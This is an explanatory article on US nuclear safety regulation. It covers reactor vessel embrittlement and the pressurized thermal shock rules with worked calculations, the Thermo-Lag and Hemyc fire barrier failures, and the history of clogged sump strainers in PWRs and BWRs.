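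The NRC considered making such voluntary initiatives a general policy but dropped the idea. According to Libra, commenters feared that companies would lose the protection of the backfit rule and that the agency would enforce voluntary programmes. The BWR project continued. The NRC's licence renewal guidance, reproduced in EPRI's *XI.M9 (NUREG-1801 R2)*, uses the project's approved reports as the basis for inspecting and repairing vessel components.

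The owners can now make some changes without prior approval under NEI's screening process. In a 2025 presentation published by the NRC, EPRI set out two limits on its use. Owners may not use it to drop inspections of a component that an NRC-approved assessment classed as important to safety and in need of ageing management, or to remove the regular inspections that would reveal a worsening trend. The second limit matters because predictions of where BWRs would crack have often been wrong. Commonwealth Edison found the cracks at H5 only because it inspected a weld that the guidance had not prioritised.

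## Reactor vessel embrittlement and the pressurized thermal shock rule

No US licensee has ever replaced the vessel of a commercial power reactor, although licensees can replace cracked pipes and worn steam generators. Neutrons from the core gradually make the vessel's steel more brittle, and in a PWR a sudden flow of cold water could then crack the vessel. The NRC staff report *Impacts of Embrittlement on Reactor Pressure Vessel Integrity from a Risk-Informed Perspective* (Rudland, Hiser and colleagues, 2022) states that a catastrophic vessel failure would exceed what the emergency cooling systems can handle.

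### How neutrons embrittle steel

Vessel steel is brittle when cold and can snap at a crack. When hot, it is tough and stretches at the crack's tip, blunting the crack. Engineers mark the change with a reference temperature, which in new vessel steel is far below a reactor's operating temperature.

Fast neutrons raise the reference temperature. A neutron knocks an iron atom out of its place in the crystal, and that atom knocks out others. The vacant places help copper atoms move through the steel and gather with nickel atoms into clusters a few nanometres across. Metal stretches when its layers of atoms slip past each other. The clusters obstruct this slipping, so the steel becomes harder and less able to blunt a crack.

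Welds often contain the most copper because manufacturers used to coat welding wire with it to prevent rust. Some wire also contained nickel, which made the new weld tougher. Manufacturers could use one batch of wire in several vessels, so reactors at different plants can have the same vulnerable weld metal.

### The Rancho Seco transient

In an overcooling accident, cold water reaches the inside of the vessel wall. The hotter metal behind the inner surface keeps it from shrinking as it cools, which puts the surface under tension. Pressure inside the vessel adds to that tension, a combination called pressurized thermal shock. According to the Federal Register's *Alternate Fracture Toughness Requirements for Protection Against Pressurized Thermal Shock Events* (2010), the combined stress makes a fracture more likely if brittle steel already contains a flaw. Boiling water reactors are much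 less exposed to such shocks because their pressure falls as the water cools.

On 20 March 1978, an operator at Rancho Seco, a Babcock & Wilcox plant near Sacramento, California, dropped a light bulb while replacing it in a control panel. The bulb caused a short circuit that cut power to much of the plant's instrumentation. False signals led the control system to reduce the feedwater, and the reactor shut down. Too much feedwater then entered the steam generators, cooling the reactor coolant by about 300 °F (170 °C) in little more than an hour while its pressure stayed high.

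The vessel survived. The NRC believed the overcooling was the most severe at any plant up to that time, but considerably less severe than it would have taken to threaten a failure. The reactor had been in commercial service for only three years, so its steel had absorbed relatively few neutrons.

Other plants had also overcooled. A draft staff evaluation by the NRC (1982) lists three events at H. B. Robinson in South Carolina between 1970 and 1975, the Three Mile Island accident, and the tube rupture at Ginna. According to Novak (1981), in *Board Notification*, preliminary calculations at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 1981 predicted that the vessel of Oconee 1 would fail in a transient like Rancho Seco's or after a break in a main steam pipe. Researchers were still checking whether such models were too pessimistic.

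In December 1981 the NRC declared pressurized thermal shock an unresolved safety issue, A-49. According to NRC's *Item 49 Pressurized Thermal Shock*, past events could have threatened a vessel if more equipment had failed or the steel had been more heavily irradiated. The Commission approved a rule, 10 CFR 50.61, in July 1985. NRC's *Loss of Integrated Control System Power and Overcooling Transient at Rancho Seco* reports that the plant overcooled again on 26 December 1985, after its control system lost power. The Commission published a guide to plant-specific analyses in February 1987, and NRC's *Item A-49* lists the issue as resolved with new requirements.

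### The 1985 rule

The rule requires each PWR licensee to predict what the reference temperature of every plate, forging and weld around the core will be when the licence expires. The limit is 270 °F (132 °C) for plates, forgings and axial welds, which run up the vessel, and 300 °F (149 °C) for circumferential welds, which run around it. Pressure causes about twice as much stress around a cylinder's circumference as along its length, so a crack along an axial weld is more dangerous.

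eCFR's *Fracture toughness requirements for protection against pressurized thermal shock events* gives the calculation:

Reference temperature = initial value + margin + irradiation shift

Irradiation shift = CF × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log f)

Here f is the fluence, the number of fast neutrons that have struck each square centimetre of the inner wall, in units of 10¹⁹. CF is the chemistry factor in °F, which depends on the copper and nickel in the steel. The rule gives these values for welds:

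| Copper | No nickel | 0.6% nickel | 1% nickel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.10% | 44 | 122 | 135 |
| 0.20% | 88 | 160 | 223 |
| 0.30% | 131 | 194 | 257 |

Nickel has no effect on the factor when there is almost no copper, but with 0.20 per cent copper, adding 1 per cent nickel more than doubles it.

Take an axial weld with a chemistry factor of 150 °F, which corresponds to about 0.17 per cent copper and 0.6 per cent nickel. Its initial value is 0 °F, the rule's generic figure for welds made with a flux called Linde 80. The margin is twice the combined standard deviation of the initial value (17 °F) and the shift (28 °F):

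2 × √(17² + 28²) ≈ 66 °F

The predicted temperatures are:

| Fluence (10¹⁹ neutrons per cm²) | Shift | Reference temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 °F | 216 °F |
| 2 | 178 °F | 244 °F |
| 4 | 203 °F | 269 °F |
| 8 | 223 °F | 289 °F |

At a fluence of 4 × 10¹⁹, the weld is 1 °F below its limit. If it were a circumferential weld, it would be about 31 °F below its limit.

A licensee that expects to exceed a limit must first take reasonably practicable steps to reduce the number of neutrons reaching the vessel wall, such as putting partly used fuel at the edge of the core. If that will not be enough, it must submit a safety analysis at least three years before the vessel reaches the limit. The NRC can then approve further operation, with changes to equipment or procedures if necessary. The licensee can also anneal the vessel, which means heating it to restore some of its toughness, but no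 US licensee has done this to a commercial reactor vessel.

### Surveillance capsules

Operators keep steel samples inside the vessel in surveillance capsules. The NRC requires these capsules if the vessel's peak fluence will exceed 10¹⁷ neutrons per square centimetre by the end of its design life. The capsules sit closer to the core than the vessel wall does and typically receive more neutrons, so the samples show how the wall will behave later.

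Once a capsule is out of the vessel, laboratory technicians remove the small notched steel bars inside it and strike them with a pendulum at different temperatures. They find the temperature at which a bar absorbs 30 foot-pounds (41 joules) as it breaks. The measured shift is how much that temperature has risen since the steel was new.

The licensee must use these measurements if they are credible. To be credible, for example, they must come from a capsule that contained the material that limits the vessel's life and whose temperature was within 25 °F of the wall's. The results can raise or lower the predicted shift. They also halve its standard deviation, which would reduce the margin in the example from 66 °F to 44 °F. If the measurements confirmed the predicted shift, the reference temperature at 4 × 10¹⁹ would fall from 269 °F to 247 °F.

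If a licensee has poor records and cannot establish a weld's composition by any method the rule allows, it must assume 0.35 per cent copper and 1 per cent nickel. These values give a chemistry factor of 272 °F. At a fluence of 2 × 10¹⁹, the shift alone is then 323 °F, which is above either limit.

### Yankee Rowe

Yankee Rowe, a small PWR in Massachusetts that had started up in 1960, closed partly because evidence about the condition of its reactor vessel was missing. Its owner, Yankee Atomic Electric Company, wanted to extend the plant's licence beyond 40 years. But NRC reviewers found that the company did not know how much copper some of the vessel's welds contained and had stopped testing surveillance samples in the 1960s. The vessel had also run cooler than most, which worsens embrittlement because less of the damage heals during operation. Its stainless steel lining made the metal underneath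 hard to inspect for flaws.

In 1991 the Union of Concerned Scientists and a local group petitioned the NRC to close the plant. The Commission at first let it keep operating, but its staff later recommended a shutdown, and the company stopped the reactor on 1 October. Nobody had shown that the vessel would fail in an overcooling accident, but the company could not show with enough confidence that it would survive. Making a case for restarting would have required costly tests, and the small plant earned too little to justify a long investigation. In February 1992 the company decided to close it permanently.

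### The 2010 alternative rule

The 1985 limits relied on calculations that used cautious assumptions where data were missing. Starting in the late 1990s, the NRC and its contractors repeated the analysis for Oconee 1, Beaver Valley 1 and Palisades. They estimated how often different overcooling accidents would occur and calculated how temperature and pressure would change in each. They then simulated many vessels with varying flaws and toughness and counted how often a crack went through the wall.

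The new estimates of risk were much lower. Researchers had cut up welds from vessels that never entered service and found that most flaws were small and buried in the wall, where an overcooling accident puts less stress on them. The older calculations had placed the flaws at the inner surface, assumed the whole vessel was as brittle as its most brittle part, and given operators little credit for stopping an accident.

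The NRC adopted an alternative rule, 10 CFR 50.61a, in January 2010. It is based on a limit of one through-wall crack per million reactor-years. If all 63 US PWRs were at that limit, the fleet would average one such crack in about 16,000 years. The NRC's earlier guide had accepted a frequency five times as high. The new rule could set a stricter risk limit and still allow more embrittlement because the estimated risk at each level of embrittlement had fallen.

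The temperature limits for vessel walls up to 9.5 inches (24 cm) thick are:

| Part of the vessel | 1985 rule, with margin | 2010 rule, without margin |
|---|---|---|
| Axial welds | 270 °F | 269 °F |
| Plates | 270 °F | 356 °F |
| Circumferential welds | 300 °F | 312 °F |

The limits for axial welds look almost the same, but the newer rule does not add a margin to the predicted temperature, since the simulations had already allowed for uncertainty. Without its margin, the weld in the example would be at 203 °F, or 66 °F below the limit instead of 1 °F. (The newer rule also has its own formula for the shift, so the actual result would differ.)

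A licensee needs NRC approval to use the alternative. It must inspect the vessel and show that the flaws are no larger or more numerous than the analysis assumed. It must also test whether its surveillance data fit the new formula. These conditions matter because the relaxed limits depend on assumptions about flaws that operators cannot see directly.

Palisades, whose welds are among the most embrittled in the country, used the alternative. Its then owner, Entergy, expected the welds to reach the 1985 limit in 2017, and the NRC approved the switch in 2015. Environmental groups argued that Entergy should test more surveillance samples instead of relying on calculations, but an NRC licensing board rejected their challenge. If Palisades restarts, its vessel will again absorb neutrons, under a licence that runs to 2031.

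### The formula at high fluence

The current shift formula in the 1985 rule dates from the mid-1980s, when engineers had little data from heavily irradiated steel. It predicts that each doubling of fluence adds less embrittlement than the one before. In the example, the shift rises by 28 °F between 1 and 2 × 10¹⁹, but by only 19 °F between 4 and 8 × 10¹⁹. Surveillance samples show that embrittlement levels off less than the formula predicts.

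According to Rudland and colleagues, the formula begins to underpredict embrittlement at a fluence of about 3 × 10¹⁹, and the error becomes statistically significant at 6 × 10¹⁹. They expected 60 per cent of operating PWRs to exceed the lower fluence within 80 years of operation and 25 per cent to exceed the higher one. Many licensees have also postponed tests of their remaining capsules, so the tests that could reveal the error are becoming less frequent as it grows. Some plan to test only one more capsule, at the fluence expected at the end of an 80-year licence, however long ago they tested the last one.

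To estimate the risk, the staff examined about 200 materials from 21 plants, mostly plants with high fluence. They replaced the old formula with one from a newer standard, ASTM E900-15. The estimated frequency of through-wall cracks after 80 years was less than a tenth of the one-in-a-million limit at every plant.

This is good evidence against an immediate fleet-wide danger from thermal shock, because the sample concentrated on the plants most likely to have a problem. It is weaker evidence about any one vessel, because the staff found large uncertainties in applying the general results to individual plants. They had also assessed several other recent concerns about vessels, such as hydrogen damage and uneven carbon in large forgings, only one at a time.

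The error also affects routine operation. Licensees use the formula to decide how warm the vessel must be before they raise its pressure. If they underestimate embrittlement, they may pressurize the vessel while it is too cool to have the intended safety margin.

NuScale Power, which designs small reactors, made the opposite complaint, that the existing method was overly conservative for a vessel that runs at a low temperature. The method adds about one degree of embrittlement for each degree that the vessel runs below 525 °F. In 2019 NuScale petitioned the NRC to permit ASTM E900-15 as an alternative. In *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking on Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement*, the NRC's executive director, Dorman (2021), recommended denying the petition, but the Commission did not agree until June 2025.

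The NRC replied in *Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement for Steel Reactor Vessels* (2025) that the method was not overly conservative in the cases the agency had evaluated, including NuScale's design. The formula may well be adequate for NuScale's vessel but still underpredict embrittlement in old, heavily irradiated ones. It is less clear why NuScale should not have had the option of using a formula that the NRC's staff trusted for their own risk study.

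### The rule change under way

In March 2022 the staff proposed a limited change to the rules that would require more surveillance tests during long-term operation and correct the formula only for materials with high fluence. Chairman Hanson approved the plan that October (Hanson, 2022, *Chairman Hanson's Comments on SECY-22-0019*), but the Commission did not authorize work on it until 15 July 2025. Two commissioners approved the plan and a third approved it in part, according to NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025).

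The Commission wanted licensees to have a choice of methods. Marzano (2025), in *Commissioner Marzano Vote Comments on SECY-22-0019*, argued that rules not tied to a single formula would need fewer amendments as new data arrived. The Commission told the staff to consider letting licensees adopt other approaches voluntarily, which could eventually give NuScale much of what it had requested. According to Poehler (2026), in *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking*, the Commission also told the staff to explore whether AI could analyse existing embrittlement data to supplement future sample tests.

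In June 2026 the staff released a white paper on possible changes but had no schedule for the rule. NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) gives the work high priority but no date for a proposed text. The agency scheduled a meeting for 17 November 2026 on newer formulas, direct measurement of fracture toughness and more flexible surveillance programmes, according to NRC's *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation* (2026).

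The NRC has proposed extending licence renewals from 20 years to 40, according to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. Licensees must update their embrittlement predictions when they apply to extend a licence, or when the predictions change significantly. With longer renewals, the NRC would have fewer scheduled reviews of those predictions and would depend more on regular capsule tests to reveal errors.

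## Thermo-Lag fire barriers

More than 80 reactors used the fire barrier material Thermo-Lag 330-1 when tests began to show that it could fail well before its rated time. Many licensees had relied on test reports supplied by the manufacturer for their fire barriers.

### Browns Ferry and Appendix R

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam seal, and the fire spread along the cables and damaged several safety systems. Plants have duplicate sets of shutdown equipment, called trains, but one fire can disable both if their cables run close together. An NRC review group recommended better protection for these cables.

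In 1980 the NRC adopted Appendix R to its reactor regulations, 10 CFR Part 50. It requires one train of the equipment that shuts down and cools the reactor to stay free of fire damage. Where both trains run through the same area outside the containment, the licensee has three main choices:

- put a barrier between them that can withstand a fire for three hours;
- enclose one train in a one-hour barrier, and install fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment;
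- keep the trains more than 20 feet (6 metres) apart with nothing combustible between them, and install the same detectors and sprinklers.

Appendix R applies to plants licensed before 1979, and newer plants have fire protection conditions in their licences. An NRC manager told the Commission in 1992 that licensees preferred to rely on distance between cables where they had the room. Many licensees wrapped the cables in fire barriers where they lacked the room.

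### The material and its test reports

Thermal Science, a St. Louis company, sold Thermo-Lag as rigid panels and as pieces shaped to fit around conduits, the metal pipes that carry cables. The NRC's *Electric Raceway Fire Barrier Systems in U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2010) classes it as an ablative material, meaning that it absorbs heat as its surface turns to gas and char. This should keep the cables cool until too little of the material remains. A wire mesh called stress skin holds the hot material together. Installers filled the joints with a paste of the same material and fastened steel bands around the outside.

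To rate a barrier, a laboratory heats a sample in a furnace that reaches about 1,700 °F (925 °C) within an hour. The temperature inside the barrier should stay below 325 °F (163 °C) for the full rating period of one or three hours. The sample must have the same materials, dimensions and joints as the barrier in the plant. Since nobody can test every arrangement, the NRC let licensees justify differences with an engineering evaluation.

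Thermal Science gave its test reports to licensees or their engineering firms. Some licensees then applied results from small enclosures to much larger ones, and several built Thermo-Lag walls or vaults without any supporting test report. NRC staff later reviewed about 40 reports, most of them from the manufacturer. According to the NRC's *Thermo-Lag 330-1 Fire Barriers* (1992), the reports lacked dimensioned drawings and enough detail about materials and construction. Most of the tested arrangements were also unlike the barriers the staff had seen in plants.

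In April 1992 an NRC review team called Thermo-Lag's fire ratings "indeterminate". At a Commission meeting that July, NRC chairman Ivan Selin asked for an explanation in plain English, according to the transcript, *Briefing on Status of Staff Efforts to Resolve Thermo-Lag Fire Barrier Issues* (1992). The team's leader agreed with Selin that the reports did not prove what they were supposed to prove. How well the material would perform remained uncertain.

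A licensee could inspect its barriers and confirm that workers had followed the manufacturer's instructions, but an inspection could not show that a barrier built that way would withstand a fire for an hour. If the original test was unsound, every plant that relied on it lost its evidence that the barriers would work, even if its workers had installed them correctly.

Licensees had some excuse because, by the NRC's later account, cable wraps were a new approach and definitive test standards for them were uncertain when installation began. But in 1986 the agency published guidance on how to judge the tests and any departures from them, and the review team concluded that neither licensees nor the NRC had applied it consistently.

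### The failure at River Bend

Gulf States Utilities found the first signs of trouble in early 1987, when its inspectors noticed damaged barriers at the River Bend plant in Louisiana. During repairs, the company found that the installers had not followed the manufacturer's specifications. Two years later it learned that a subcontractor approved by Thermal Science had removed stress skin and structural ribs from the panels.

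These discoveries suggested a problem with workmanship. To check the design itself, the company had its own staff build a three-hour barrier around an aluminium cable tray 30 inches (76 cm) wide, following the published instructions. Southwest Research Institute tested it in October 1989. A power cable failed after 60 minutes, the barrier disintegrated after 77 and the tray collapsed after 82, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-47* (1991).

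The NRC sent that notice to other licensees in August 1991, more than 21 months after the test. By then it knew that at least 40 facilities used the material.

### The tests of 1992

Texas Utilities responded to the notice by testing full-size copies of the barriers at its Comanche Peak plant. The NRC also sponsored tests of small panels at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory. The table combines results from River Bend with those in the NRC's *Bulletin 92-01* (1992) and its August supplement.

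| Test | Required time | Time to exceed 325 °F | Further damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Bend, 30-inch tray, October 1989 | 3 h | 45 to 80 min, depending on the sensor | Tray collapsed at 82 min |
| Comanche Peak, 12-inch tray, June 1992 | 1 h | Not exceeded | None reported |
| Comanche Peak, 30-inch tray, June 1992 | 1 h | 25 min | Joint separated at 41 min and a circuit failed |
| Comanche Peak, 24-inch tray with a branch, August 1992 | 1 h | 47 min | Five openings at joints and seams |
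| Comanche Peak, 30-inch tray, August 1992 | 1 h | 30 min | Five openings, with cables up to 700 °F |
| NIST, one-hour panel, mesh away from fire | 1 h | 22 min | Burned through at 46 min |
| NIST, one-hour panel, mesh towards fire | 1 h | 34 min | No burn-through |
| NIST, three-hour panel, mesh held at edges | 3 h | 2 h 20 min | No burn-through |
| NIST, three-hour panel, mesh trimmed | 3 h | 45 min | Burned through at 1 h 20 min |
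| NIST, two one-hour panels, mesh trimmed | 3 h | 1 h 26 min | Burned through at 2 h 3 min |
| NIST, two one-hour panels, mesh held at edges | 3 h | 2 h 40 min | No burn-through |

After the August tests, the NRC concluded that Thermo-Lag barriers of any size could fail early. The June tests had suggested that size mattered, because the narrow tray passed and the cables in a five-inch conduit were undamaged. But the June samples had more insulation on their supports than the barriers installed at Comanche Peak. For the August tests, the company insulated the supports as it had in the plant, and the barriers failed, mainly at joints and seams.

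The NIST panels had no joints, yet none met its rating. In the first test, the side away from the fire became slightly hotter than the furnace because the panel was burning. A small difference in the test had a large effect on the three-hour panels, which lasted three times as long before exceeding the limit when the edge of the furnace held the mesh in place. The one-hour panel did better with its mesh on the side the manufacturer advised against. The NRC did not treat these small tests as definitive, but they confirmed its doubts about the material.

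### The bulletin and the generic letter

The NRC issued Bulletin 92-01 on 24 June 1992, five days after the first wide tray failed at Comanche Peak. The bulletin asked licensees to find Thermo-Lag on small conduits and on trays wider than 14 inches, take compensatory measures there, and reply within 30 days. The NRC invoked the compliance exception to the backfit rule because the plants were already required to have working barriers.

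On 28 August the agency extended the request to conduits and trays of every size, and to walls, ceilings and equipment enclosures. Licensees now had to treat a Thermo-Lag barrier as inoperable unless a successful test applied to their plant. Generic Letter 92-08, issued on 17 December, gave licensees 120 days to state, under 50.54(f), whether valid tests supported their barriers and whether the installed barriers matched the tested ones.

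The letter also raised a problem with cables in normal service. Wrapped cables lose heat less easily, so they must carry less current. Between 1981 and 1985, Thermal Science gave licensees reports that put the reduction at about 5 to 12 per cent for cable trays in one-hour barriers. In 1986 it reported 28 per cent. The testing laboratory calculated 36 per cent after letting temperatures settle for longer, but reported that figure only to Thermal Science, not to licensees or the NRC. The tests differed in other ways, so the figures may not be directly comparable. If licensees had used too low a figure, their cables could overheat and age faster.

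### Years of fire watches

The usual compensatory measure was a fire watch, a person who patrols the affected rooms looking for fire. River Bend had begun hourly watches in 1987, and the bulletin led other plants to use them in 1992.

An hourly patrol is a weak substitute for a barrier if it is the only way to discover a fire. If a fire starts at a random moment, the patrol arrives 30 minutes later on average. At Comanche Peak, the 30-inch trays exceeded the temperature limit after 25 and 30 minutes. However, areas with one-hour barriers should also have had detectors and sprinklers, and a patrol can prevent fires by reporting hazards such as rubbish or leaking oil.

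Murley (1992), head of the NRC's reactor office, argued in *Planned Actions to Address the Issues* that these combined defences made the plants safe enough for the time being. He noted that rooms with shutdown equipment usually contained little that could burn, and that a real fire would heat up more slowly than the test furnace. These were good reasons not to shut down 80 reactors, but they supported only a temporary arrangement. In October 1996, Thermo-Lag was still in 46 plants, according to the advocacy group Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS). Plants that had not finished repairs by 1998 had needed compensatory measures for about six years.

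### The Inspector General's criticism

In August 1992 the NRC's Inspector General reported that the staff had accepted the manufacturer's unsound test results and had failed to follow up later signs of trouble. The staff agreed, and Murley acknowledged "shallow reviews", poor follow-up and weak management involvement in fire protection. He estimated that resolving the technical problems would take seven staff-years, plus $950,000 for outside laboratories.

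A staff reassessment in February 1993 found that some staff had been reluctant to act because they thought fire protection problems were rarely serious, and that the failures had caused "at least a 3 to 5 year delay". Selin quoted the reassessment to a House subcommittee that March, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. He promised that the NRC would also evaluate other manufacturers' barriers.

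According to NIRS, the NRC proposed a $900,000 fine against Thermal Science in October 1996, alleging that the company had deliberately given inaccurate or incomplete information about the barrier.

### Different repairs and the 1998 orders

No single repair suited every plant, because the barriers differed in size and joints, and the rooms differed in what could burn. Licensees could strengthen a barrier by adding another layer. In one Comanche Peak test of conduits, only the cables behind an added layer stayed below 325 °F. At River Bend, all the strengthened barriers passed new tests except the three-hour barrier on a cable tray. Extra material traps more heat in normal service, so it can reduce the current the cables may carry.

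A licensee could instead replace Thermo-Lag with a barrier that had passed suitable tests, or reroute the cables so that they no longer needed one. If a room contained little fuel, the licensee could ask the NRC for an exemption from part of the fire rules.

In 1998 the NRC issued confirmatory orders because neither the bulletin nor the generic letter could compel these repairs. A confirmatory order legally binds a licensee to actions it has already agreed to take. The orders set completion dates, so a licensee could no longer let its schedule slip without violating an order.

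NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, later alleged that many licensees had not made the agreed repairs and were relying instead on "unapproved and largely unanalyzed" manual actions, such as sending a worker to open a valve by hand after a fire had damaged its cable. It cited Crystal River in Florida as an example and accused the NRC of not enforcing its rules. The group's technical concern is fair. A worker may be able to replace the function of a burned cable, but only if there is enough time and a safe route to the equipment.

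### Hemyc

After promising to check other barriers, the NRC examined Hemyc, a blanket of ceramic fibre in a heat-resistant cover. In 1983 the agency had approved Hemyc as a one-hour barrier at Waterford in Louisiana, based on a test at a Spanish nuclear plant. NIST tested a small sample in September 1993, and it lasted 23 minutes.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General found no sign that the agency had told licensees about this result or followed it up. Staff had concentrated on Thermo-Lag because more plants used it. In 1999 inspectors at Shearon Harris in North Carolina questioned the test reports for Hemyc, including the one from Spain. The following August the NRC judged that report "inconclusive", 17 years after accepting it. An NRC engineer who reviewed the reports in 2005 noticed that the temperatures of some samples had fallen while the furnace was heating them.

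The NRC asked the industry to address the problem voluntarily. The industry replied in 2001 that licensees complied with the rules because the NRC had accepted the original tests. This argument had some legal force but was not evidence that Hemyc worked. Disagreement over who should pay for new tests contributed to the delay.

The NRC sponsored a full-scale test in March 2005. Parts of the sample exceeded 325 °F after 13 to 42 minutes. The agency issued a generic letter in April 2006, more than 12 years after the NIST test. Fifteen reactors had Hemyc at the time. Some licensees planned to replace it and others sought exemptions. The NRC had accepted all the replies by the end of 2007 and left its normal inspections to check the promised work. The Inspector General noted that the agency had not scheduled or budgeted for inspections to check the repairs.

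### The risk-informed alternative

The industry had also told the NRC that Hemyc was safe when judged by risk, even if it did not meet the one-hour requirement. Since 2004 the NRC has let licensees make this kind of argument under NFPA 805, a standard the National Fire Protection Association published in 2001. A licensee that adopts the standard can use a PRA that covers fires, and may keep a barrier with less than the usual rating if its analysis shows that the added risk is small and safety margins remain adequate.

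This lets licensees spend more on rooms where a fire could do the most harm. A 20-minute barrier may be enough beside a small electrical cabinet but not above a large pool of oil. The analysis still needs a sound estimate of how long the barrier will last.

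## Clogged sump strainers

The sump strainer in a PWR is needed only in an accident, so years of normal operation reveal little about whether it would work. Most plants' safety analyses assumed that debris would block half the strainer. The NRC concluded in 1985 that this assumption was usually too optimistic, but it did not require existing plants to change anything.

### How debris can starve a pump

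Once a PWR's emergency pumps switch from their storage tank to the sump, the plant depends on recirculation for as long as the fuel gives off dangerous heat.

The jet from the broken pipe strips insulation and paint from nearby equipment, along with bits of concrete. Analysts treat the damaged region as a sphere around the break, called the zone of influence, and express its radius in pipe diameters. Water from the break and the containment sprays washes part of the debris towards the sump, where the flow draws it onto the strainer. Fibres form a mat that traps rust, paint and dirt. As the mat builds up, the water loses more pressure passing through it.

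A pump needs a minimum pressure at its inlet. Below that pressure, vapour bubbles form in the water and collapse inside the pump. This process, called cavitation, reduces the flow and can wreck the pump. The suction margin is the pressure available at the inlet minus the pressure the pump needs, usually given in feet of water. According to the NRC's *Proposed Generic Communication; Potential Impact of Debris Blockage on Emergency Recirculation* (2004), the pumps may fail once the pressure loss across the debris exceeds this margin.

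Suppose a pump draws 8,000 gallons (30,000 litres) a minute through a strainer of 100 square feet (9 square metres). It needs 16 feet of head and has 18 available with a clean strainer, which leaves a margin of 2 feet (0.6 metres), or less than one pound per square inch. The NRC's *Potential for Loss of Post-LOCA Recirculation Capability Due to Insulation Debris Blockage* (1985) used figures close to these to describe the plants that most needed a proper debris analysis.

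The water approaches the clean strainer at about two inches a second. If debris blocks exactly half of it, the water passes through the other half at about four inches a second, and the extra pressure loss is a tiny fraction of the margin. But if the debris forms an even mat over the whole strainer, all the water must pass through it. If that costs 5 feet of head, the pump is left with:

18 − 5 = 13 feet, or 3 feet less than it needs.

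A larger strainer spreads the same debris more thinly and slows the water. If the pressure loss is proportional to both the debris thickness and the water speed, a strainer four times as large cuts the loss to one-sixteenth, or about 0.3 feet, and the pump keeps most of its margin.

This rule of thumb can fail when there is only a little fibre. A layer about an eighth of an inch (3 mm) thick can trap enough fine particles to cause a large pressure loss. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* calls this the thin-bed effect. On a 100-square-foot strainer, such a layer takes only about one cubic foot of fibre.

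### The 1985 decision

The NRC made sump performance an unresolved safety issue, A-43, in January 1979. It was concerned about debris and about whirlpools that might draw air into the pumps. According to the NRC, early research made the whirlpools seem less serious and the debris more so. An internal NRC review package shows that, before publishing their proposals for comment in 1983, the staff had planned to backfit all operating reactors.

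The staff had dropped that plan by October 1985. The amount of debris depended on each plant's insulation, layout and water flow, so no single remedy would suit every plant. The staff also considered whether containments would survive a loss of recirculation, how else plants could remove heat, how often pipes would break and what new insulation would cost. They concluded that the analysis did not support a general backfit.

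The revised guidance therefore applied only to future plants and designs. The NRC recommended, but did not require, that existing licensees use it when they replaced insulation. Existing plants could keep using the 50 per cent assumption, even though the NRC had just told their owners that it was usually not cautious enough. The NRC's own record, *Containment Emergency Sump Performance*, nevertheless ends by stating that "new requirements were established".

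### Barsebäck, Perry and Limerick

On 28 July 1992, operators were restarting Barsebäck 2, a Swedish BWR, after its annual outage when a leaking pilot valve caused a safety valve to open and release steam straight into the containment. The reactor was at no more than 2 per cent power and less than half its normal pressure. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 92-71* (1992), the steam still dislodged 440 pounds (200 kg) of mineral wool insulation, and about half of this washed into the suppression pool. Two strainers partly clogged, and after about an hour one pump showed signs of cavitation. The operators cleared the strainers by sending water back through them, then shut the reactor down safely.

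The plant's safety analysis had assumed operators would not need to clear the strainers for the first ten hours. The Swedish regulator kept Barsebäck 2 and four similar reactors shut until the problem was solved. The NRC acknowledged that the event was directly relevant to its 1985 study and began to reconsider its decision against a backfit.

Perry, a BWR in Ohio, had two similar problems in early 1993. Debris in the suppression pool clogged strainers in January, so the licensee replaced them and cleaned the pool. The NRC reported that the strainers clogged again two months later. Glass fibres from temporary air filters had fallen into the pool, settled on a strainer and trapped rust particles. In both cases the pressure bent the strainers.

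On 11 September 1995, a relief valve stuck open at Limerick 1 in Pennsylvania while the reactor was at full power. Operators shut down the reactor, and about half an hour later the flow through one of the pumps cooling the suppression pool began to fluctuate. A diver afterwards found a thin mat of fibre and sludge covering almost all of that pump loop's strainers. The fibres were a polymer, not insulation, and the licensee never identified their source with certainty.

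None of these reactors had suffered a pipe break. BWR pumps use water from the suppression pool in ordinary operation, so clogging could show up without a major accident. A PWR's sump is normally dry, so the same problem could go unnoticed until recirculation was essential.

### New strainers for boiling-water reactors

In Bulletin 93-02, issued in May 1993, the NRC asked BWR and PWR licensees to remove air filters and other temporary fibrous material from the containment. In a February 1994 supplement, it asked BWR licensees to take further interim measures. It informed PWR licensees of the new evidence but did not request those measures from them. After the Limerick event, the NRC issued Bulletin 95-02, asking BWR licensees to test their pumps, inspect the strainers and set up a programme for cleaning the suppression pools.

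The NRC staff also studied a typical BWR in detail and found that its emergency pumps would probably lose their suction margin after a large break, possibly in less than ten minutes. The staff found no type of BWR containment that would prevent the problem.

The NRC's *Bulletin 96-03* (1996) asked every BWR licensee but one for a permanent solution. The options were a large strainer with no moving parts, a smaller one that cleaned itself with a blade or brush, or equipment for flushing debris off the strainer. The staff preferred the large strainer because it did not depend on an operator or on machinery that had to work in the pool during an accident, but some licensees might struggle to support it firmly enough to withstand the surging water after a pipe break.

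The NRC let the plants keep running while they made the changes. Licensees had trained their operators and identified other sources of water, and the owners group calculated that operators would have 25 to 35 minutes to start using them. The NRC also considered a large pipe break unlikely. BWR licensees installed larger strainers, and the NRC completed its reviews in 2001.

### Issue 191 and the 69 cases

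The BWR research showed that a pipe break could produce more and finer debris than the NRC had assumed in 1985. It also showed that fibres and particles together could block the flow far more than the same amount of either alone. The NRC opened Issue 191 for PWRs in September 1996. According to the NRC's *Issue 191*, the agency considered it "nearly-resolved" that month because an action plan already existed. The NRC ranked the issue HIGH in 1998 and closed it in 2019.

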